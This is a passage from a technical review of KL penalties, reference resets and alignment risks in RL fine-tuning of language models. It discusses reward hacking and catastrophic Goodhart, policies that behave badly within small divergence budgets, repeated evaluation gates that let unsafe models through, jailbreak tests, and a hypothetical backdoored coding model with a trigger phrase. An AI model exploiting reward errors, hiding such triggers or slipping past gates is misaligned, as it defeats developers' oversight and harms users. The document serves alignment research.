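The last column is each response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.865. Response B gains more than A because the model already produces it more often. A's probability falls, even though A is the best response and the average reward rises. The fall is small and temporary in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct a task in which the best response's probability becomes exponentially small. The response then has almost no effect on the gradient, and learning stalls.

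Their theorem concerns a single prompt and a model with one adjustable number per response. Training uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with exact gradients and a step size α (unrelated to TR-DPO's α) of at most 1/5. For any target error ε up to 1/64, there is a task with rewards of at most 1 and a starting coverage of at most 6 where the number of steps T needed to get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there satisfies:

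T ≥ constant · C_worst/(α√ε), with C_worst = exp(Θ(1/√ε))

C_worst is the coverage at some point during training, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The result holds for every strength of KL penalty toward the starting model, including zero. The penalty has to be weak, with β of order ε or less, or the model could never get within ε of the maximum reward. A penalty that weak noticeably pulls the model back toward the starting model only after the collapse. The optimum, which is the reward-tilted reference, gives the best response at least as much probability as the starting model did, but the model takes a very long path to reach it.

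With resets, β can stay large. Each stage has a nearby target, the reward-tilted version of the latest model, and the next stage starts from there. If the model reached every target exactly, the best response would never lose probability, and the gap to the maximum reward after t stages would be at most β · ln C/t. A second theorem allows for errors. After T stages, the gap is at most:

β · ln(2C)/T

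This requires each stage to end within 1/(64 · C · T² · ln(eT)) nats of its target. With C = 6 and β = 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 249 stages, each accurate to about six billionths of a nat. In this case, at least 80% of prompts then keep at least half of their original probability of a best response throughout training. Huang and colleagues point out that common recipes take only one to four gradient steps per stage. There is little reason to think that these recipes meet the accuracy condition.

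For a full guarantee on the number of steps, they assume that training adjusts only a final layer over frozen features and that the reward is linear in the same features. The bound then grows as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially in 1/√ε. Ignoring constants, the exponential is larger only for errors ε below about 0.0035, so the theoretical advantage may matter mainly when training aims for very high reward. In a simulation on a modified version of their task, resetting the reference every 100 steps avoided the long plateau. The theory treats each response as a single unit and does not cover agents that work over many steps.

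The result also suggests a risk for alignment. Resets let the model reach the maximum of whatever reward the developer supplies, even if the scorer rewards flattery. If two responses earn the same reward, exact resets leave their relative probabilities unchanged, so a model that refuses 99 times for every time it complies would keep that ratio if the reward treated both alike. In a real network, however, an update on programming can disturb refusals through shared weights. The reward doesn't correct this error, and once the reference is reset to the changed model, the penalty doesn't either.

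### Training without a reference penalty

Some recipes, such as GLM-5's, drop the reference penalty altogether. Lambert gives two reasons for the trend. First, automatic checks of answers are harder to exploit than a model of human preferences, so there is less need for a penalty to limit exploitation. Second, instability in long tasks comes mostly from differences between the model being trained and the copy that generated the responses, which may be slightly older or run on different software. In his group's work on a model that operates a terminal, instability was absent below five assistant turns and increased beyond ten.

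Newer methods therefore ignore tokens on which these two copies disagree too much. They still limit the model's distance from a reference, but that reference is now the copy that produced the current batch, so it is updated almost continuously.

The distinction can be blurry, as with Moonshot's Kimi models. Huang and colleagues describe the loss for Kimi K1.5 and K2 as implicitly penalizing movement away from the most recent version of the model, while Lambert says that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model. They may be describing much the same practice, because comparing a model with the version that generated its data does not require a separate, long-lived reference.

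Liu and colleagues argue that removing the penalty makes sense for base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, but not in every case. Their starting model could already reason coherently, and a small penalty kept its outputs more varied and its training more stable. But they still judge success by task performance, as do the researchers who removed the penalty.

### What a reset accepts

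Keeping the reference fixed is safer for alignment because a reset builds unwanted changes into the reference along with the wanted ones. Suppose an update makes a model better at programming but also raises its compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 2%. In the next cycle, a penalty for diverging from the original model on harmful prompts would still push compliance back toward 1%. After a reset, the baseline would be 2%, and the penalty would discourage a return to 1%.

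In the third ProRL run, the model repeated its answers endlessly. Liu and colleagues noticed this because they tracked response length. A reset at that moment would have made the repetitive model the reference. Their validation set covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and one logic puzzle, so they could have missed a loss of refusals.

| Work | When the reference moves | Main measure of success | Tests of harmful behaviour |
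|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Every step or every τ steps | Preferences of a GPT-4 judge | Harmlessness scores; jailbreaks |
| Liu and colleagues | When scores fall or level off | Accuracy on reasoning tasks | None |
| Li and colleagues | When KL exceeds a threshold | Preferences of GPT-4 and human judges | None |
| Huang and colleagues | After each stage | Reward | None |

Gorbatovski and colleagues come closest to testing alignment. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities that included helpfulness and harmlessness. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, models with a moving reference received higher average ratings, and they could move further from it before their ratings fell. This is some evidence that distance from the start is not harmful in itself. But the starting model had only had supervised fine-tuning, and the update was itself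 the alignment training, using preference data that rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

Their jailbreak test could not distinguish the methods. One attack succeeded against every model on every prompt, and the other attack's best single template succeeded 94% to 99% of the time.

The arguments for moving the reference and for fixing it partly concern different prompts. In the theorem by Huang and colleagues, the penalty applies to the same prompt as the reward, so it must be weak enough for the answer to change. But a developer training a model to program does not need to change its answers to requests for weapons advice. On those requests, a strong penalty for departing from the original model still allows high reward on programming, except where the two kinds of answers depend on the same weights.

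### Two penalties with different references

One compromise uses a penalty toward the recent model for stability and another toward the original for its values:

E[r] − β₁ · KL(π || recent) − β₀ · KL(π || original)

If both penalties apply to the same prompts and the reward stays the same, repeated cycles approach the optimum for the fixed reference alone at strength β₀. The recent reference affects only how quickly the model gets there. In the earlier example, where the original complies with a bad request 1% of the time and the reward favours compliance by β, setting both strengths to β raises compliance to 1.6% after one cycle, 2.1% after two and at most 2.7%. Re-anchoring alone raised it to 99.6% after ten cycles. Each exact solution tilts the original slightly further toward higher reward, so the highest-reward response never becomes rarer.

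The design still has both drawbacks of a fixed reference on those prompts. β₀ limits the final reward, and the model gradually loses what it learned in earlier cycles. If a later cycle's reward does not depend on something the model learned earlier, the shift in log-odds from that learning is multiplied by β₁/(β₁ + β₀) each cycle, which is one half when the two strengths are equal.

Measuring the two penalties on different prompts should avoid much of this. The penalty toward the recent model would use the new task's prompts, and the penalty toward the original would use a varied set of alignment prompts. Each half has some experimental support. ProRL moved the reference on task prompts, and Azarbal and colleagues kept a model close to its original version on alignment examples. The combination is only a proposal, and none of the four works on moving references tests it. Stacked EWC penalties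 are the most similar method that has been tested, since they tie the weights to both old and recent versions, but they also make the weights harder to change with each cycle.

### Resets that require an alignment evaluation

A developer could also allow a reset only if the model passes an alignment evaluation. If it fails, the old reference stays in place and continues to pull the model back. ProRL already based resets on evaluation results, but it reset the reference when task scores fell and did not check alignment first. A check based on refusals, honesty or acceptance of correction is still a proposal.

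The gate should compare each candidate with the original model. If it instead compares each candidate with the previous reference and allows attack success to rise by up to two percentage points, ten resets can add 20 points without any candidate failing.

Repeated testing can also let through a model that should fail. Suppose a candidate passes if it complies with no more than 10 of 500 harmful prompts, a rate of 2%. A model whose true rate is 3% will pass about one time in nine by chance. If the developer tries again after each failure, with fresh prompts and little change in the model, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 70%. A larger test or a stricter threshold for repeated attempts would reduce this risk. The gate would still miss any behaviour that the evaluation does not cover, and the reset would make that behaviour part of the new reference.

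### A cap on distance from the original

With a cap, the reference used for training can move freely, but the total divergence from the original must stay below a limit. For a single reward, the best model under a cap is also the best model under a fixed-reference penalty of some strength. In practice, a cap lets the developer choose a limit in nats instead of guessing β.

Early work on human feedback tested a similar idea, an adaptive controller that adjusts β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Lambert also describes a variant that doubles or halves β, and later controllers borrowed from engineering. Because these methods use a target rather than a maximum, they weaken the penalty when the divergence is below the target and let the model move further from the reference, whereas a cap would do nothing. The original controller can also respond slowly, since doubling β takes 35 adjustments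 even at its limit of 2% each.

SafeAdapt enforces a true limit by returning weights to a certified box, but only in small control tasks. For language models, combining a moving reference with a hard cap on distance from the aligned original is still a proposal. The cap would need to apply to alignment prompts, because otherwise ordinary learning would use up the allowed distance. Even on those prompts, a harmless change of style would count toward the same cap as a new willingness to help with weapons.

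### Returning the model to its start

Elastic Reset moves the model itself, whereas the other designs decide where the reference goes. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) train with reinforcement learning and keep a moving average of the weights. At regular intervals, they replace the model with the average and then set the average back to the original model, so the next average contains only part of the latest changes. For example, if the average takes in 1% of the current weights at each step, the original's direct share is still 37% after 100 steps.

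This method pulls the model back without adding a penalty to the loss. The researchers tested it on a small translation task, generating positive film reviews, and a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA chatbot that answers technical questions. They report higher reward than with the standard KL penalty for the same amount of drift. The model loses some reward at each reset but recovers quickly, because the average retains part of what it has learned.

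In those experiments, drift mainly meant damage to the model's general use of language, and the resets took place within a single training run. Over many update cycles, resetting the model toward the original would also weaken skills from earlier cycles unless the developer trained on them again, because a reset affects every weight, including those unrelated to alignment. A test on an aligned model would have to measure refusals and earlier skills just after each reset as well as at the end of training, since the training that recovers the reward could also bring back the unwanted behaviour.

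## Can a model stay close to its reference and still behave badly?

How much a KL penalty discourages a bad response depends on how unlikely that response is under the reference. If the reference gives the response with probability q, a model can give it every time with a reverse KL of −ln q nats. That is 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand response and 20 nats for a one-in-485-million response. A small divergence therefore rules out bad behaviour only if the reference was already extremely unlikely to produce it. Staying close to the reference also helps only if the reference itself behaves well, which it may not.

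### Imitating a trusted person

The reference model only approximates the person or intended behavior that developers usually trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a reference trained to predict a trusted person's actions. This training makes KL(person || reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(model || reference) small, but keeping both small does not limit KL(model || person). Suppose the person never commits some harmful act, the reference commits it 0.1% of the time, and the updated model commits it 1% of the time. Then KL(person || reference) is 0.001 nats and KL(model || reference) is 0.014 nats, but KL(model || person) is infinite.

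Their main theorem explains why a good predictor would give some probability to acts the person would never commit. It concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every program that could be producing the person's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program imitates the person accurately. Another does the same until some event E happens, then pursues a goal U as effectively as it can. The second program is longer by Δ, the number of bits needed to describe E, U and a search for good plans.

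The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no one can distinguish them using earlier data. The predictor must therefore keep giving programs of the second kind a combined weight of at least about 2^−Δ. Once E happens, a model can follow one of these programs with a total KL of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 100, the total would be at most about 69 nats however long the model kept acting, which averages 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens.

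More training data hardly helps. Its only effect is to make the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They don't reject KL as the measure, because a limit on total variation would be worse. Even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted person, optimizing under that limit would raise the probability only of actions that maximize the flawed reward.

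The theorem shows that a harmful policy with a small divergence from the reference exists, not that training will find it. The result matters for safety only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, as it might if an agent could seize control of its own reward. The theorem also assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor, which no real language model is, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment.

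In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open model that had not been aligned, played the student and also served as the reference. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies were. A fixed penalty per token either failed to restrain the agent or stopped it from learning, so the researchers built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

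With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and many replies fit into one conversation when the teacher was silent. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the reference also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the unmodified reference to be the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents.

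Empty replies were no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total KL budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total KL instead of KL per token. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to a simple pattern that a human teacher would almost never follow while adding little KL divergence. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing plans are themselves simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. It also had only six usable training runs.

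An aligned checkpoint may assign much lower probabilities to bad behaviour than Mixtral did to silence. But a model that refuses a certain request 99.9% of the time can switch to full compliance with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, well within the smaller budget.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. If three plausible models give an action 2%, 0.1% and zero, the reference gives it zero, and no policy with a finite divergence from the reference can take it. The reference's probabilities then sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. With high probability, a policy is at least as close to the trusted person as it is to this reference. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a language model.

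### Rare errors in the reward

The reward can also cause trouble because it is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective" for what people want, and the reference can't correct every mistake in it. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if the reference gives two outputs the same probability, the proxy reward alone determines which one the optimal policy is more likely to produce.

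In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of true value and an error. Their result depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. This policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time but occasionally gives a response with an extremely high proxy reward.

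Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference. The table shows the effect of the model giving extreme responses more often than the reference does. For comparison, the fourth column gives the largest possible rise at the same KL if the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, a different measure of distance.

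| Frequency of extreme responses | Error in each exceeds | Average rise in reward | Largest rise with normal errors | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 316 | 4.7 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 8.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.0024 | 16.1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 billion | 150 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 32.2 |

From one row to the next, the reward rises and the KL falls, because the extreme responses become rarer faster than the logarithm of their probability ratio grows. If true value is light-tailed, its average can barely change at such a small divergence, so the model gets an enormous reward but is no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word, since the model is on average about as good as its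 reference, but the rare responses could do serious harm.

Outcomes are much better when the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed. If the true value also has no upper limit, it grows without bound as the penalty weakens. For example, when the error and the true value are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value.

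Independence is essential, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it. In one of their examples, true value is normally distributed and the scorer makes errors only on mediocre responses, within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields mediocre responses that the scorer has overrated.

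Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found nothing dangerous. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A better search might have found more dangerous sequences. Earlier researchers had also seen true performance fall as they optimized harder against small reward models, a decline that Kwa and colleagues suspect was due to dependence between error and value.

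The theorem also does not predict where training will end up. With an ordinary KL penalty, they expect both the reward and the divergence to grow, which could still improve true value. They are more worried about a cap on KL or a controller that holds it near a target. Once the proxy reward is large, the most efficient way to raise it further within a fixed KL limit may be to make the rare exploits more extreme and let the quality of the other responses slip. This is a drawback of the capped designs for a moving reference, at least when the reward has no upper limit. A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail test, removes the heavy tail, though it can still be wrong.

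The path training takes also affects the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compares resetting the reference with a single run under a proportionally weaker penalty. The two approaches have the same optimum and reached similar proxy rewards, but true reward was significantly higher with resets.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

One response is to improve the reward model and rely less on the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. The KL penalty greatly improved results with the ordinary model, but training with the pessimistic one worked better without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty partly compensates for a bad reward model. However, a reward model that is accurate on the new task would not by itself preserve refusals on other prompts.

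Another response is to change the measure of distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(π || π_ref) = [1/(α − 1)] · ln E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α]

As α approaches 1, this becomes reverse KL. At higher orders, a few responses with very large probability ratios dominate the average, so the order-2 values in the table rise as the KL values fall. For any reward with finite variance, a limit of 0.01 nats at order 2 lets the average reward rise by at most a tenth of its standard deviation under the reference.

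They tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a small reward model for training and a stronger one for evaluation. Ordinary reward models also looked roughly light-tailed to them, so they made the tail heavier by raising each score's magnitude to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. With KL, the training reward kept rising while scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi orders from 2 to 10, the stronger reward model's scores typically rose and then levelled off.

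The comparison is probably biased toward the Rényi penalty. All the runs used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence between two given models never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty. Comparing runs that learned the same amount would show how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the penalty rather than its strength.

In a second experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues left the scores unaltered and trained a model to attack a reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, including sequences that make no sense as text. The attack alone produced a heavier upper tail. With KL, an independent reward model's scores again rose and then fell, while at orders 2 and 4 they levelled off. This set-up deliberately leaves the attacked reward model vulnerable and doesn't give it the prompts, but the results show that optimization can create extreme errors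 that ordinary sampling would rarely reveal.

### Small changes over long tasks

A model that acts over many steps can choose nearly the same actions as its reference and still end up in very different situations. Suppose an agent makes up to 500 decisions, and the chance that it deletes a database at each one is 0.1% under the reference and 1% after an update. The KL at each decision is only 0.014 nats, but the chance that the database is deleted by the end rises from 39% to 99%. Adding up the divergence over the decisions the updated agent makes before it deletes the database gives 1.4 nats, which is a clearer warning than the divergence at a single decision.

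*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simulated insulin pump. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step has action probabilities similar to the reference's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

They prove that this weakness is general. For almost any penalty on the average difference between action distributions, there is a task where a policy improves the penalized proxy reward but lowers the true reward. They therefore penalize differences in occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters over time. They measure these differences with the χ² divergence, which takes the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference's, averages it under the new policy, and subtracts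 one. Like the Rényi divergence of order 2, it grows quickly when that ratio is large.

Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards in the situations the reference encounters. If rewards are in units of their standard deviations under the reference, then:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

With r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and χ² of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference sometimes reaches.

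Nobody can compute the occupancy measure exactly for a complex task, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish situations the new policy reaches from those the reference reaches, and use its output to estimate the penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for each penalty at its best strength. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
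|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse in true reward, but the action penalty often had to keep the policy very close to the reference to do so. In the insulin task, the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. A developer who can't measure the true reward would find it harder to choose the best penalty strength, although the occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

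For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two kinds of KL are equal because the prompts stay the same. In that setting, Laidlaw and colleagues could compare only KL with χ². The true reward was 16.8 with KL and 16.9 with χ², compared with 16.4 for the reference model. The distinction between the two kinds of KL matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their actions change what they encounter next. An occupancy penalty for such an agent would require records of the aligned model doing similar work.

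### Flaws inherited from the reference

Even a perfect measure of distance from the reference doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse. Raising a model's compliance with a harmful request from 1% to 99% produces the same KL divergence as lowering it from 99% to 1%. If a jailbreak works on the aligned checkpoint 99% of the time, a KL penalty computed on that jailbreak penalizes fixing the flaw as strongly as it would have penalized introducing it. Goel and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their backdoor test, where their adaptive penalty preserved much of a Qwen model's existing compliance with harmful requests.

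In the Bayesian terms of Korbak, Perez and Buckley, a reward that does not depend on a fault provides no evidence against it. If the reference flatters users in 30% of its answers and the reward does not depend on flattery, the optimal model will flatter them at the same rate. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), staying close to a poor reference limits how good the model can become, but weakening the penalty lets the model exploit errors in the reward.

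Hidden objectives are a harder case. Suppose an aligned coding model inserts a security flaw whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, without its developers knowing. An output penalty protects the flaw if the penalty's prompts include the phrase, and doesn't directly affect it otherwise. A weight-space penalty would tend to preserve the weights behind the flaw too. These conclusions follow from the formulas. Elcock, Alssum, Kaczér and their colleagues did not plant hidden objectives in their reference models, so their experiments don't show how well one would survive a penalized update.

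The reference may also have no sensible behaviour to preserve. A model aligned as a chatbot might, when first given control of a payment system, ask for confirmation before 60% of payments and make the rest without asking. A model with zero divergence from it would do the same, even though nobody chose that behaviour. One could train several aligned checkpoints separately and treat disagreement between them on an input as a sign that the reference is unreliable there. Cohen and colleagues see some promise in ensembles but are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all its members might overlook the same possibility.

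### Outdated references

A frozen reference can also become wrong as the world changes. Suppose it names the former holder of an office 99% of the time, and the new training data name the successor. With a forward KL penalty at β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the model names the successor only 67% of the time and the former holder 33%. Later penalized updates without data on the subject could undo even this partial correction.

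Changes in norms are harder to handle than changes in facts. If a developer decides that the model should discuss drug doses with clinicians, the affected prompts are probably among those chosen to preserve the old policy. With an output penalty, the developer can resolve the conflict by removing these prompts from the penalty's prompt set, provided it can identify them all. Exempting one topic from a weight-space penalty is harder because the same weights are used for many topics.

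A developer could also keep the reference's weights frozen and add a note to its prompt stating the new fact or rule, but only on the prompts it affects. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning similarly adds a demonstration to the teacher's prompt. If the note led the reference to name the successor 95% of the time, the optimum in the example would rise from 67% to 98%. This method is untested for updating a safety reference, and it would work only if the reference followed the note reliably.
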